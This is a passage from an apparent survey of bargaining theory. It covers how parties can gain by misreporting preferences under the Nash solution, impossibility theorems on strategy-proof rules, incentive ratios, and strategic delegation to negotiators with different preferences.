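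This rule is peculiar because a tiny change in one report can transform the outcome. Kıbrıs shows that continuous rules prevent this failure but still allow another. Suppose two parties with 0.5 units of money each truly value a unit of park at 0.7, but both declare 0.2. The park then appears to be worth less than it costs, so nobody builds it. Neither party can fix this alone, because it would have to pay 0.8 per unit for something it values at 0.7. Each ends up with 0.5, although spending all the money on the park would have given each 0.7. Interiority excludes this outcome because a party that could not do without a park would be willing to pay the 0.8.

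### Ties and inefficient equilibria

The equilibria with linear reports depend heavily on how the rule breaks ties. When both parties claim to value wheat and rice equally, splitting each good equally gives the same Nash product as giving party 1 all the wheat and party 2 all the rice. Under their true utilities, each party gets 0.5 from the first division and 0.8 from the second. In Kıbrıs's version of the game, each party reports a utility function and names a division. If the average of the named divisions is among the tied ones, the rule selects it. Otherwise, the rule selects a fixed one. The parties therefore have to agree on the division as well as on the prices.

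With wheat and rice, the parties can avoid the tie by exaggerating slightly less. If party 1 reports 0.51 for wheat and party 2 reports 0.51 for rice, each gets the good it prefers, and neither could raise its utility by more than about 0.004 by changing its report. This doesn't work for the parties with utilities $(x^{2/3}y^{1/3})^{1/2}$ and $x^{1/3}y^{2/3}$. If their linear reports differed in this way, each would get all of one good and none of the other, so both would have zero utility.

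The theorem also leaves out equilibria in which the reports are not linear. Sobel gave what Gómez calls a "non-pathological example" of these, and Gómez notes that nobody had described the full set of equilibria for parties with private tastes. Equilibria with nonlinear reports can be inefficient. Suppose both parties claim that wheat and rice are useful mainly in equal amounts, with a utility of 0.9 times the smaller of the two shares plus 0.1 times the larger. The Nash solution for these reports gives each party half of each good.

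Party 1 would like more wheat, but party 2 now claims to need a great deal of rice in exchange for a little wheat. Even if party 1 gave up all its rice, the midpoint guarantee would limit it to 5/9 of the wheat, which is worth only 0.44 to it. Party 1 does better to stay with the equal division, and so does party 2, so each gets 0.5 when both could have had 0.8. Unlike the efficient equilibrium, this one does not depend on a tie-breaking rule, because only the equal division maximises the reported product.

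Other rules allow stronger results. In *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism*, Sobel (1998) considered a rule that rescales each party's utility to a common range and then maximises the sum. Again, every constrained equal-income competitive allocation is an equilibrium outcome, but here the result holds for any number of parties. Sobel also gave conditions under which these are the only equilibrium outcomes, as long as the parties do not choose their reports at random.

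### Agreeing on a pair of lies

There may be many equilibria even if the parties report only linear utilities. In the wheat and rice example, both parties could report 0.3 for wheat and 0.7 for rice. Party 1 would buy all the wheat for 0.3 and spend its remaining 0.2 on 2/7 of the rice. Its true utility would be about 0.86, compared with 0.57 for party 2. At these prices party 1 would want more wheat than exists, so the allocation is competitive only in the constrained sense. Any common value for wheat between 0.2 and 0.8 gives an equilibrium, and party 1 prefers low values while party 2 prefers high ones.

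At a value of 0.2, party 2 reports its true tastes and party 1 copies them. The lie at the start of this section, taken to its limit, is therefore an equilibrium outcome. Party 2 gets 0.3 less than if both were honest, but it can't do better by changing its own report. Interiority rules out this range of constrained outcomes, because no party would spend its whole budget on one good and the limit on purchases never matters.

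Kıbrıs suggests that a social planner could steer the parties to a competitive allocation by announcing the theorem or by accepting only linear reports. Accepting only linear reports would exclude the claims about equal amounts, but the parties still would not know which values to report. The market prices depend on both parties' true tastes, and the theorem is meant for parties who do not know each other's tastes. Sobel's result therefore seems more convincing as a description of where experienced bargainers might settle than as a prediction for two strangers who each report once.

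Coordination may also favour whoever is prepared to lie. *Sincere and sophisticated players in an equal-income market* (Velez, 2015) analyses the division of objects and money among people who always report honestly and people who report strategically. The strategic people settle on equal-income competitive allocations for which no other such allocation would make them all better off, and they gain at the expense of the honest ones. Velez finds that honest people usually still get more than the minimum they could have secured, but in the wheat and rice example, an honest party 2 facing a well-informed liar gets exactly that minimum, 0.5.

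## Whether a bargaining rule can be made proof against misreporting

An arbitrator who wants honest reports might replace the Nash solution with a strategy-proof rule, under which honesty is always a best choice. Theorems from the study of voting rule out most such rules. The remaining ones leave some of the possible gains unrealized or make little use of what the parties know about themselves. An arbitrator can also accept a weaker condition than strategy-proofness, but then has to tolerate some lying or know what the parties believe about each other.

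### When the rule picks a sure outcome

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, applies to rules that use the parties' rankings to choose a single outcome without chance. If there are at least three outcomes and each party may submit any ranking of them, every such rule that is Pareto-optimal and strategy-proof is a dictatorship, in which one party always gets its favourite outcome.

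Most of the argument for two parties and three outcomes takes only a few steps. Suppose party 1 ranks the outcomes A, B, C and party 2 ranks them B, A, C. Both like C least, so the rule picks A or B. Say it picks A. (If it picks B, the same argument works with the parties' roles swapped.)

- Suppose party 2 submits B, C, A instead. The rule can't pick C, because both parties rank B above it. It can't pick B either, or party 2 would have gained by submitting this ranking in the first place. So it still picks A, which party 2 now ranks last.
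- If party 1's ranking is A, C, B, it must also get A against this opponent, since it could get A by submitting A, B, C.
- Suppose some other report by party 2 led to B or C while party 1 ranked A first. A party 2 that liked A least would then submit that report and gain. Strategy-proofness excludes this, so party 1 gets A whenever it ranks A first.

Similar steps give party 1 the same power over B and C.

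Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, derived the result from a more general theorem about game forms, which are games without utilities attached to the outcomes. In a game form, the parties may submit utility numbers, offers or anything else. If chance plays no role, a game form guarantees every player a dominant strategy, whatever their utilities, only if one player decides the outcome or at most two outcomes are possible. An arbitrator therefore can't avoid the problem by asking the parties for different information.

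### When the rule may use a lottery

The theorem for sure outcomes does not cover the Nash solution, which can select a lottery. In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) proved that every strategy-proof rule that turns rankings into probabilities amounts to a random draw among simpler rules. Under each simpler rule, either only one party can affect the outcome or only two fixed outcomes can occur.

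If every outcome the lottery can draw must also be Pareto-optimal, the only remaining rule is random dictatorship, in which a party chosen by chance picks the outcome. If the lottery itself must be Pareto-optimal, the same party must always decide.

*Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (Gibbard, 1978) lets the parties' choices reflect their utilities as well as their rankings. If there are finitely many outcomes and available reports, the strategy-proof rules are still mixtures of rules that only one party can affect and rules that allow only two outcomes. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) credits Aanund Hylland with a related result from 1980, which allows parties to be indifferent between outcomes and finds that the only reasonable strategy-proof rules are variants of random dictatorship.

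Random dictatorship can miss a good compromise. Armstrong's three outcomes, A, B and C, are worth 0.1, 0.5 and 1 to one party and 1, 0.5 and 0.1 to the other. If a coin toss decides who chooses, each party expects 0.55, the same as under the Nash solution with honest reporting, and neither can gain by lying. But if B were worth 0.9 to both parties, the Nash solution would select B, while random dictatorship would still give each an expected 0.55, because the winner of the toss would choose the outcome worth 1 to them.

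A two-outcome rule is closer to ordinary bargaining. The arbitrator announces one agreement in advance, and it takes effect only if both parties accept. An honest answer is always best, but the parties lose any gains they could have made from a different agreement. Each party can refuse under this rule, whereas a random dictator can impose something worse than disagreement. If the dictator could choose only deals that the other party claims to accept, that party would again have an incentive to falsely reject good deals.

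### Why other bargaining rules do not escape

The Nash solution allows more than two outcomes, responds to both parties' reports and always selects a lottery that is Pareto-optimal according to those reports. Gibbard's theorems imply that it can't also be strategy-proof. The same reasoning applies to the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule and to relative utilitarianism, the rule Sobel studied that maximises the sum of rescaled utilities.

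The three rules differ in how much they reward a given lie. Suppose two parties with square-root utility divide one unit. If both are honest, each gets half under all three rules. If one of them claims to be risk-neutral, its share rises to 0.62 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, 0.67 under Nash's and 0.75 under relative utilitarianism. The lie gains more under relative utilitarianism than under Nash's rule because relative utilitarianism maximizes the sum of rescaled utilities rather than their product, and the sum does not fall towards zero when the honest party gets very little.

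Gibbard's theorems do not cover the division of a single good, because they assume that a party may have any preferences, and here everyone knows that each party wants more. An equal split is strategy-proof and treats the parties alike, and it is Pareto-optimal as long as neither party is risk-seeking. But it depends on how much of the good each party physically receives, which Nash's model leaves out.

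Kıbrıs describes a 1969 result by Lloyd Shapley about two-party rules that use only the feasible set and the disagreement point. If such a rule ignores risk attitudes, so that the physical agreement stays the same whenever a party's utility function is replaced by another with the same ranking, it must either give one party everything or always end in disagreement.

To see why, suppose the efficient agreements are those at which $u_1 + u_2 = 1$, and disagreement gives both parties zero. Replacing $u_1$ with $\sqrt{u_1}$ and $u_2$ with $1 - \sqrt{1 - u_2}$ preserves each party's ranking of the agreements, and the new utilities still add up to 1 at every efficient agreement. The problem looks the same as before, so the rule must select the same pair of utilities. But the agreement that used to give the pair (1/4, 3/4) now gives (1/2, 1/2), and every other point has moved too, except the two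 ends of the line and the disagreement point.

With several goods or projects, strategy-proofness is hard to combine with other desirable properties, even when preferences are very simple. Brandl and colleagues (2021) studied how to divide a budget among projects when each voter names the projects it approves of and cares only about the total share those projects receive. They proved that no strategy-proof rule is both Pareto-optimal and certain to spend something on at least one of each voter's approved projects. *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* (Aziz, Lederer and Vollen, 2026) builds on this theorem.

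### Throwing part of the goods away

An arbitrator who gives up Pareto optimality can keep strategy-proofness by destroying some of the goods. Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012), in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division*, constructed a rule of this kind, the Partial Allocation mechanism. It first finds the division $x^*$ that maximises the product of the parties' reported values. It then lets each party keep only a fraction of its bundle and discards the rest. With equal weights, party $i$ keeps the fraction

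$$f_i = \frac{\prod_{j \neq i} v_j(x^*)}{\prod_{j \neq i} v_j(x^*_{-i})},$$

where $v_j$ is party $j$'s reported value and $x^*_{-i}$ is the division that would maximise the product if party $i$ were absent. The more a party's presence costs the others, the smaller the fraction it keeps.

The mechanism applies to valuations that double when a bundle doubles, so party $i$ gets $f_i$ times its value for its bundle in $x^*$. This payoff equals the product of all the parties' values at $x^*$, divided by a number that party $i$ can't influence. The rule chooses $x^*$ to maximise this product, so a party does best by reporting its true valuation, whatever the others report.

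In the wheat and rice example, party 1 values the wheat at 0.8 and the rice at 0.2, and party 2 the reverse. If both report honestly, the rule first assigns each party its favourite good. Party 2 would have a value of 1 if it were alone but has 0.8 with party 1 present, so party 1 keeps 80% of the wheat. Party 2 likewise keeps 80% of the rice, and each ends up with 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 instead of 0.8.

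If party 1 imitates party 2's tastes, the first step gives party 1 a bundle it values at nearly 0.875, as the Nash solution would. But this leaves party 2 with half of its maximum value, so party 1 keeps half of its bundle and gets about 0.44. The lie also cuts party 2's final value from 0.64 to about 0.25.

The mechanism guarantees each of two equally weighted parties at least half the value it would get under the honest Nash solution. With more parties the guarantee falls, but never below $1/e$, or about 37%. The worst case is a single good. The mechanism would assign each of two parties half the good but let each keep only half of that share, so half the good would go to waste. Splitting the good equally is also strategy-proof and wastes nothing.

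Splitting every good equally is also strategy-proof, and it would give each party 0.5 in the wheat and rice example. Because Partial Allocation discards some of the goods, it beats an equal split only if tastes differ enough. If each party valued its favourite good at 0.7 and the other at 0.3, each would get 0.49 by reporting honestly, slightly less than from an equal split. The value of the favourite good has to exceed about 0.71 for Partial Allocation to do better.

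Cole and colleagues also proved that no strategy-proof rule can guarantee two parties more than three quarters of their honest Nash values, and that this limit falls towards one half as the number of parties grows. The two-party proof uses $2k$ ordinary items and one favourite item for each party. Each party values its favourite at $2k + 1$ and every other item at 1. The Nash solution gives each party its favourite and half of the ordinary items, which that party values at $3k + 1$ in total.

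Suppose one party claims to value all items equally. The Nash solution for these reports gives it everything except the other party's favourite. A rule that guarantees a fraction $\rho$ of the Nash value must give it about $\rho$ of those items, possibly including $\rho$ of its own favourite. That share is really worth about $4k\rho$ to it. To keep both parties honest, the rule must give each at least that much for a true report. The rule can't give both of them more than $3k + 1$, so for large $k$, $\rho$ can be at most 3/4.

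A second mechanism by Cole and colleagues can give a better guarantee, depending on the prices in a market where every party has a budget of 1. The guarantee is the lowest ratio, among all the goods, of a good's price to that price rounded up to a whole number. Wheat and rice each have a price of 1, so the guarantee is 100%, or the full 0.8. If both parties had tastes of 0.2 and 0.8, the prices would be 0.4 and 1.6 and the guarantee only 40%. The mechanism is intended for cases such as Czechoslovakia's privatisation of 1,491 firms in the early 1990s, when so many citizens bid that most prices would have been high.

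Neither mechanism requires the arbitrator to know anything about the parties' beliefs, but the arbitrator must be able to destroy goods, or at least withhold them permanently. In the wheat and rice example, both parties would prefer to share the discarded fifth of each good once the reports are in. If they expect the arbitrator to allow this, honest reporting may no longer be their best choice.

### Accepting a limited reward for lying

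Another option is to keep the Nash solution and measure how much a party can gain by misreporting. The incentive ratio of a rule is the largest factor by which misreporting can multiply a party's utility. A strategy-proof rule has a ratio of 1. In the wheat and rice example, the best lie raised party 1's utility from 0.8 to 0.875, a factor of about 1.09.

With two parties, lying can at most double a party's utility, measured from the disagreement point, because the midpoint guarantee gives an honest party at least half of the most it could get by lying. Armstrong's liar nearly doubled its utility, from 0.55 to 1.

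The liar's gain has a tighter limit of 50% if the parties have concave utilities and can't claim that any division is worse than disagreement. When the outcome moves from the honest Nash solution to any other feasible division, the parties' percentage gains in utility add up to at most zero. After a lie, the honest party still has at least half of its best possible utility, so it has lost at most 50%, and the liar has gained at most 50%.

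This limit is exact. Suppose party 1 values wheat and rice equally, at 1 each, and party 2 wants only rice. If both report honestly, party 1 gets the wheat and party 2 gets the rice. If party 1 claims that wheat is almost worthless, the rule gives party 1 nearly half of the rice as well as the wheat, which party 2 has no use for. Party 1's true utility then rises from 1 to almost 1.5.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (*Incentive Analysis of Collusion in Fair Division*, 2025) use a similar example with $n$ parties and $n$ goods, in which a lie multiplies the liar's utility by $2 - 1/n$. Their analysis uses the match between the Nash solution for linear utilities and the outcome of a Fisher market with equal incomes, where each buyer has the same fixed budget and no other use for money.

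A liar can't more than double its utility in the market, even though its lie changes the prices. It can't spend more than its budget on goods whose prices rise, so at the old prices its holdings of these goods would cost at most one budget. The other buyers spend at least as much as before on goods whose prices fall, so the liar gets no more of those, measured at the old prices, than it did when honest, and they too would cost at most one budget. Its new bundle would thus have cost at most two budgets at the old prices, and twice the budget buys at most twice the utility.

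Aziz and colleagues proved, without a market argument, that the ratio of a party's utility from lying to its utility from honesty is at most 2, and that this bound is tight, for any number of parties with concave, nonnegative utilities. When one more party joins a Nash division, the product of the others' utilities falls by a factor of at most $e$, or about 2.7. This limits how much a lie can reduce the others' utilities. If the liar more than doubled its utility, its percentage gain would exceed the others' combined percentage losses, and no move away from the honest Nash solution can have that effect.

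They also found that several natural alternatives do no better. A rule that maximises the sum of some other strictly concave function of the voters' utilities has a ratio of at least 2. Any rule that matches one of the Nash solution's main fairness guarantees, under which the average utility of any group that approves of a common project is at least the group's share of the voters, also has a ratio of at least 2. Under a rule that raises the lowest utilities first, the ratio grows in proportion to the number of projects. In simulated votes, someone could manipulate the Nash solution under almost every set of preferences, but the gains were small.

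The requirement that utilities are never negative matters much more in large groups. Suppose ten risk-neutral parties share one unit, so that each gets a tenth if all are honest. If the rule accepts one party's false claim that any share below 0.98 is worse for it than no deal, that party gets about 0.98, almost ten times its honest share.

Huang and colleagues extended the analysis to coalitions. No coalition, whatever its size, can more than double every member's utility. But if the other members only require that they not lose, one member of a coalition of size $c$ can get close to $c + 1$ times its honest utility. In their example, where two of ten parties collude, that member gets 2.8 times its honest utility.

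Both papers argue that a ratio of 2 may be low enough in practice, because finding a good lie takes effort and knowledge of the other parties' preferences. This is plausible for small stakes, but the ratio measures only how much the liar can gain and leaves out the harm to others. In the wheat and rice example, party 1 gained 9% by lying, which cut party 2's utility by more than a third.

### Using what the parties believe about each other

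Instead of strategy-proofness, an arbitrator could require only that honesty be best for each party on average, given what that party believes about the others. Roger Myerson's *Incentive Compatibility and the Bargaining Problem* (1979) builds a bargaining solution on this weaker requirement.

Myerson first restricted the feasible set to expected utilities that the parties can reach when each has an incentive to be honest. He showed that this set is convex, so a version of the Nash product can be maximised over it. The version he used, from John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, treats each set of preferences a party might have as a separate bargainer. It multiplies together the expected gains of these bargainers, each raised to the power of the probability that the party has those preferences. The product is thus maximised only over schemes in which no party gains by lying, instead of being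 applied to reports that may be false.

Requiring honesty can still prevent some mutually beneficial trades. Suppose a seller's cost for an object and a buyer's value for it are independent, and each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no scheme can then ensure a trade whenever the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost. The theorem assumes that both parties are risk-neutral, that each may decline to take part and that no outsider subsidises the trade.

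If all worthwhile trades took place, the expected gain would be 1/6, or about 0.167. A fixed price of 1/2, which each side can accept or refuse, is strategy-proof but yields only 0.125. The best scheme that relies on the parties' beliefs yields about 0.141, and under it they trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/4.

A rule designed around the parties' beliefs can therefore recover some of the gains from trade lost by requiring strategy-proofness, but the arbitrator has to know those beliefs. The scheme that works best when values are evenly spread may not keep the parties honest if, for example, the buyer thinks the seller's cost is probably low. An arbitrator who sets a fixed price doesn't need to know what the parties believe.

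### Building the lies into the rule

If an arbitrator can predict how parties would misreport under a bargaining rule, it can build those misreports into a new rule. It asks each party for its true preferences, works out what that party would have reported under the original rule, and applies the original rule to those reports. A party then gains nothing by lying, because the arbitrator already makes the misreport the party would have chosen. This is the idea behind the revelation principle. *A revelation principle for obviously strategy-proof implementation* explains that, for dominant strategies, anyone studying what rules can achieve need only consider rules that ask the parties directly what they know.

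In the simple case of trade between the buyer and the seller, if both are risk-neutral, the Nash solution splits the gain equally, so the price is halfway between the reported value and the reported cost. Chatterjee and Samuelson showed in 1983 that there is an equilibrium in which a buyer with value $v$ reports $\tfrac{2}{3}v + \tfrac{1}{12}$ and a seller with cost $c$ reports $\tfrac{2}{3}c + \tfrac{1}{4}$. An arbitrator can apply these formulas to honest reports. If $v = 0.8$ and $c = 0.2$, the adjusted reports are about 0.62 and 0.38, and the parties trade at 0.50.

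If $v = 0.6$ and $c = 0.4$, however, the adjusted reports are about 0.48 and 0.52, so there is no trade, even though both parties told the truth and would have gained from trading at 0.50. The new rule therefore violates Pareto optimality, although its average loss is no greater than the best scheme's. The arbitrator also has to leave such gains unrealised, because parties who expected a second attempt after a failed trade would have a reason to exaggerate in the first.

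When the parties divide a single good and may report only concave utilities, the same procedure produces an equal split, which is Pareto optimal but violates Nash's symmetry axiom. Suppose the first party's utility from a share $x$ is $x$, and the second party's from a share $y$ is $\sqrt{2y - y^2}$. The efficient pairs of utilities form a quarter circle, which looks the same if the parties swap places. Symmetry therefore requires that each party get a utility of 0.71, but an equal split gives the first party 0.50 and the second 0.87.

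The revelation principle does not yield a rule that is proof against misreporting when the parties divide several goods and can lie about their tastes. In Sobel's equilibria, both parties report market prices, which depend on both parties' true tastes. An arbitrator who collected honest reports could compute these prices and the resulting division. But if the parties' true utilities are linear, that division maximises the Nash product, so the new rule is the Nash solution again and the parties have the same incentive to lie. The revelation principle works when each party's best report depends only on its own preferences and beliefs, not on the other party's actual tastes.

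Some games let an arbitrator who does not know the parties' utilities reach the solution for their true utilities, but they work only if the parties know each other's utilities. Kıbrıs mentions one that Moulin designed in 1984, whose equilibrium outcome is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution for the true utilities. In 2002 Miyagawa designed a class of games that does the same for a wide range of rules, including Nash's. These games do not conflict with Gibbard's theorems, because a player's best move depends on what the others will do.

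Even a strategy-proof rule works only if the parties can tell that honesty is best. *A revelation principle for obviously strategy-proof implementation* discusses a stricter standard, under which the worst result of an honest choice must be at least as good as the best result of a lie. Accepting or refusing a fixed price meets this standard, but Partial Allocation does not. In the wheat and rice example, party 1 might get as little as 0.25 from an honest report if party 2 had the same tastes, but could get more than 0.4 from a false report against a different opponent. Honesty is still best against any given opponent, but to see this a party has to follow the proof or trust the arbitrator.

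## Bargaining through a delegate with different preferences

Even if an arbitrator could detect every false report, a party could still manipulate the Nash solution by sending someone else to bargain. If a risk-averse party appoints a risk-neutral delegate with full authority to settle, the Nash product uses the delegate's true utility function. The opponent may have to concede even if it knows exactly what the party itself would have accepted and why it chose this delegate, because the delegate really is more willing to risk a breakdown for better terms.

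Unlike a bargainer who lies about their preferences, a principal (someone who appoints a delegate) doesn't have to make the other side believe anything false. But the principal does have to find the right person, pay them and give up the power to overrule them.

### Schelling on giving up control

Schelling argued that a bargainer can gain power over an opponent by being able to bind itself, and that an agent can help in two ways. First, the bargainer can give the agent instructions that nobody can change in time. Suppose a board of directors authorises its buyer to pay 16,000 dollars for a house and cannot meet again for several months. A seller who knows this can only take the 16,000 dollars or lose the sale. Second, the bargainer can choose an agent with different incentives. An agent whose salary depends on carrying out a threat, and who loses nothing by doing so, will carry out threats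 that the bargainer would abandon.

The Nash solution treats these two agents differently. Suppose the house is worth 20,000 dollars to the buyer and 10,000 to the seller, and both are risk-neutral. The Nash solution is then a price of 15,000. An agent who shares the buyer's valuation but may not pay more than 16,000 also pays 15,000, by contraction independence. A limit of 12,000 would lower the price to 12,000. But an agent who values the house at only 16,000 splits a smaller surplus with the seller and pays 13,000. A change in preferences therefore helps the buyer even when the equivalent limit on the agent's authority would not.

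Schelling also saw how delegation could go wrong. If both sides can bind themselves and neither learns of the other's commitment in time, they may commit to incompatible positions and make no deal. An agent can also be a weaker bargainer than the principal, for example if the agent's reward depends more on reaching an agreement than on its terms.

### Choosing a delegate by attitude to risk

Since risk aversion usually reduces a bargainer's share, a risk-averse principal has a reason to send a less risk-averse delegate. Burtraw (1993) studied this in *Strategic delegation in bargaining*. If every available delegate is risk-averse or risk-neutral, Crawford and Varian's theorem about reports carries over, and each principal does best to send a risk-neutral one. Burtraw allowed a broader class of utility functions and, according to Segendorff's *Essays on Bargaining and Delegation* (1998), found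 many equilibria, as happens when parties may report any utility function.

However, the delegate's fee can outweigh the gain from delegating. Suppose a principal with square-root utility faces a risk-neutral opponent. Bargaining alone, the principal would get 1/3 of the unit. A risk-neutral delegate who takes a fraction $s$ of the winnings would win 1/2, whatever the value of $s$, because the Nash solution is scale invariant. The principal would then keep $(1-s)/2$, which is more than 1/3 only if $s$ is below 1/3.

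People who enjoy large risks may be hard to find, but a contract can make a risk-neutral delegate behave like one. If the delegate's fee is proportional to $1 - \sqrt{1-x}$, where $x$ is the share won, the delegate has the preferences that the liar in Gómez's game falsely claimed. Against an opponent with square-root utility, such a delegate can win three quarters of the unit.

The delegate also has to understand what the principal wants. In Burtraw (1993), *Bargaining with Noisy Delegation*, principals give their delegates imperfect instructions. The delegates sometimes fail to agree, and the dispute then goes to a second procedure such as arbitration. Numerical calculations gave a single equilibrium, in which risk attitudes still affected the outcome, but less than in the ordinary Nash solution. As the errors shrink to zero, this equilibrium approaches one of the many that exist when instructions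 are perfect. A small chance of misunderstanding may therefore determine which equilibrium to expect, though some talks would fail as a result.

### Choosing a delegate by taste

When there are several goods to divide, a principal can also choose a delegate whose tastes differ from their own. Jones (1989), in *Have your lawyer call my lawyer*, analysed a game in which both principals choose negotiators, who then bargain. In a leading case, unless the principals have identical tastes, each sends someone with different tastes from their own. One principal may gain at the other's expense, but often both do worse than if they had bargained in person.

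For example, suppose the two parties from the earlier sections divide two goods. Party 1's utility is $x^{2/3}y^{1/3}$ and party 2's is $x^{1/3}y^{2/3}$, so party 1 cares more about the first good. Each may send a delegate with utility $x^a y^{1-a}$, where $a$ is between 0 and 1. For simplicity, delegates are unpaid. If only party 1 delegates, its best choice is someone with $a = 0.56$, who cares less about the first good than party 1 does. This delegate gets slightly less of the first good but more of the second. If both parties delegate, party 1 chooses $a = 0.59$ and party 2 chooses $a = 0.41$.

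| | Party 1's utility | Party 2's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Neither delegates | 0.529 | 0.529 |
| Only party 1 delegates | 0.539 | 0.513 |
| Both delegate | 0.522 | 0.522 |

Each delegate's tastes are closer to the other side's than its principal's are, so the delegates trade less than the principals would like. Party 1 ends up with 59% of the first good and 41% of the second, instead of two thirds and one third. The losses in this example are small, but neither party can avoid them by dismissing its own delegate.

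According to Segendorff, Jones's main finding is that delegation cannot make both principals better off. Because the Nash solution is Pareto-optimal, delegation can only move utility from one principal to the other or waste some of it.

### Paying a delegate for failure

A principal can also make an ordinary risk-neutral delegate tougher by promising a payment if the talks fail. Kirstein (2009), in *Optimal Delegation in Nash Bargaining*, worked out what this does to the Nash solution when two risk-neutral parties divide one unit and the opponent gets nothing from disagreement. The delegate receives a fraction $s$ of the share won, or a bonus $b$ if there is no deal. If $x$ is the share won, the Nash solution maximises

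$$(sx - b)(1 - x).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$x = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{b}{s}\right).$$

With $s = 0.1$ and $b = 0.04$, the delegate wins 0.7 of the unit. The fee is 0.07, so the principal keeps 0.63, compared with 0.5 for bargaining in person. The delegate would reject any share below 0.4, since the fee would be less than the bonus for failed talks. The ratio $b/s$ thus has the same effect as a claim that disagreement is worth 0.4 of the unit, except that the claim is true of the delegate. The principal does not pay the bonus, because the talks succeed.

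If the contract's bonus is zero, the delegate wins half of the unit whatever the commission. If the delegate instead receives an extra 0.02 for closing any deal, this works like a negative bonus and the share falls to 0.4, as with the weak agent Schelling warned about.

In Kirstein's best contract, the principal sets both $s$ and $b$ equal to $u$, the amount the delegate could earn elsewhere. The formula then gives the delegate the whole unit, so the principal keeps $1 - u$ and the opponent gets nothing. Both the delegate and the opponent are then indifferent between a deal and a failure, so a cautious principal would offer a slightly smaller bonus. Kirstein (2024), in *Strategic delegation in Nash bargaining*, again finds that a small share and a high reward for failure are best, and that the delegate's bargaining skill does not affect the optimal contract.

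This advice differs from the usual theory of incentives, in which a risk-neutral agent should pay a fixed sum and keep everything the bargaining brings in. Kirstein cites an alternating-offers model by Bester and Sákovics (2001) in which that contract is best. He also suggests his result may help explain the low commissions of estate agents. An agent on a 6% commission earns only 600 dollars more by raising a house price from 420,000 to 430,000, which seems a poor incentive to bargain hard.

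His formula doesn't really explain such contracts, because they pay the delegate nothing if talks fail, and a low commission then gives no bargaining advantage. Such a contract can even hurt an owner with a good alternative. If the owner could get 0.6 of the unit without a deal, bargaining in person would bring 0.8, but a delegate who receives nothing from that alternative would settle for 0.5. To get back to 0.8, before the delegate's fee, the owner would have to promise the delegate 0.6 times the commission rate if talks fail.

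Kirstein's 2009 analysis leaves open what happens if the opponent also hires a delegate. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two ratios of bonus to commission, maximising the product of the delegates' gains gives the first side

$$x = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + r_1 - r_2),$$

as long as $r_1 + r_2$ is at most 1. When both principals use the contract with $s = 0.1$ and $b = 0.04$, the delegates split the unit equally and each principal nets 0.45.

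| | Party 2 bargains in person | Party 2 hires a delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Party 1 bargains in person | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.30, 0.63 |
| Party 1 hires a delegate | 0.63, 0.30 | 0.45, 0.45 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and hiring delegates costs each principal 0.05.

The bonuses need not stay at 0.04, however. If party 1 raises its bonus to 0.06 while party 2 keeps its contract, party 1 nets 0.54 and party 2 nets 0.36. If both raise it to 0.06, each delegate insists on at least 0.6 of the unit, so no deal is possible. The same happens whenever $b/s$ exceeds 1/2 on both sides. The principals then get nothing and owe their delegates the bonuses. When contracts are this aggressive, each principal wants to sign first.

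### Delegates who control what happens without a deal

So far, delegates have changed only the way an agreement is evaluated. Segendorff considered delegates who may also decide what their side does if the talks fail. Two nations each have one unit of resources to divide between a private good, such as health care, and a public good that benefits both, such as lower carbon emissions. If nation $k$ contributes $x_k$ to the public good, a citizen of that nation has utility

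$$x_1 + x_2 + \theta \ln(1 - x_k),$$

where a higher $\theta$ means a stronger taste for the private good. In each nation one citizen, whom we can think of as the decisive voter, is the principal and may appoint any other citizen to negotiate. The delegate receives a flat wage, so only the delegate's own opinions affect the bargaining.

Without negotiations, a principal contributes until the last bit is worth as much to her as it would be in private use, so she contributes $x_k = 1 - \theta$. In Segendorff's main example, both principals have $\theta = 0.2$ and contribute 0.8. Neither takes into account the benefit to the other nation when contributing alone, but if they negotiate in person, they agree on 0.9 each.

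If bargaining breaks down, the principals choose the contributions under low-authority delegation, while under high-authority delegation each delegate chooses for the nation.

| | Delegate's $\theta$ | Each nation's contribution | Each principal's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principals negotiate in person | none appointed | 0.90 | 1.340 |
| Delegates with low authority | 0.28 | 0.86 | 1.327 |
| No negotiations | none appointed | 0.80 | 1.278 |
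| Delegates with high authority | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.223 |

Both principals appoint people who care less about the public good than they do. With low authority, the result is still better than having no negotiations. Segendorff proves that this holds in general, since either principal could represent herself and guarantee herself at least her breakdown payoff. With high authority, both principals in the example would have been better off without negotiations. The order of the four cases is the same for both principals when one has $\theta = 0.3$ and the other 0.2.

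High authority leads to such extreme appointments because it lets a delegate threaten the other side. A delegate with $\theta = 0.5$ would contribute only 0.5 after a breakdown, where the principal would have contributed 0.8. If one nation sent this delegate and the other principal negotiated for herself, the first nation would contribute 0.69 and the second 0.92 under the Nash solution. The first principal's utility would rise from 1.34 to 1.38, and the second's would fall to 1.10. The second principal therefore has a strong reason to appoint a similar delegate. Once both have done so, the threats largely cancel out, but the delegates still undervalue the public good and agree on too little of it.

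These delegates also have more concave utility functions than their principals, which by itself would weaken their bargaining position. Segendorff finds that the effect on the disagreement point is stronger. The advice to send a risk-neutral delegate therefore depends on the disagreement point being fixed, as it is in the division of a single unit.

Principals can still end up worse off when they are able to limit their delegates' authority. In Segendorff (1998), *Delegation of Bargaining and Power*, they choose whom to send and how much power to grant, and in equilibrium they grant full power. At least one principal is worse off because both can delegate, and both may again do worse than with no negotiations. Lamprecht and Thum (2022), in *Opacity in Bargaining over Public Good Provision*, describe a similar result by Buchholz, Haupt and Peters (2005) about elections. When pollution spills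 over completely between countries, voters elect governments that place no value on the environment, and bargaining between those governments brings no gain.

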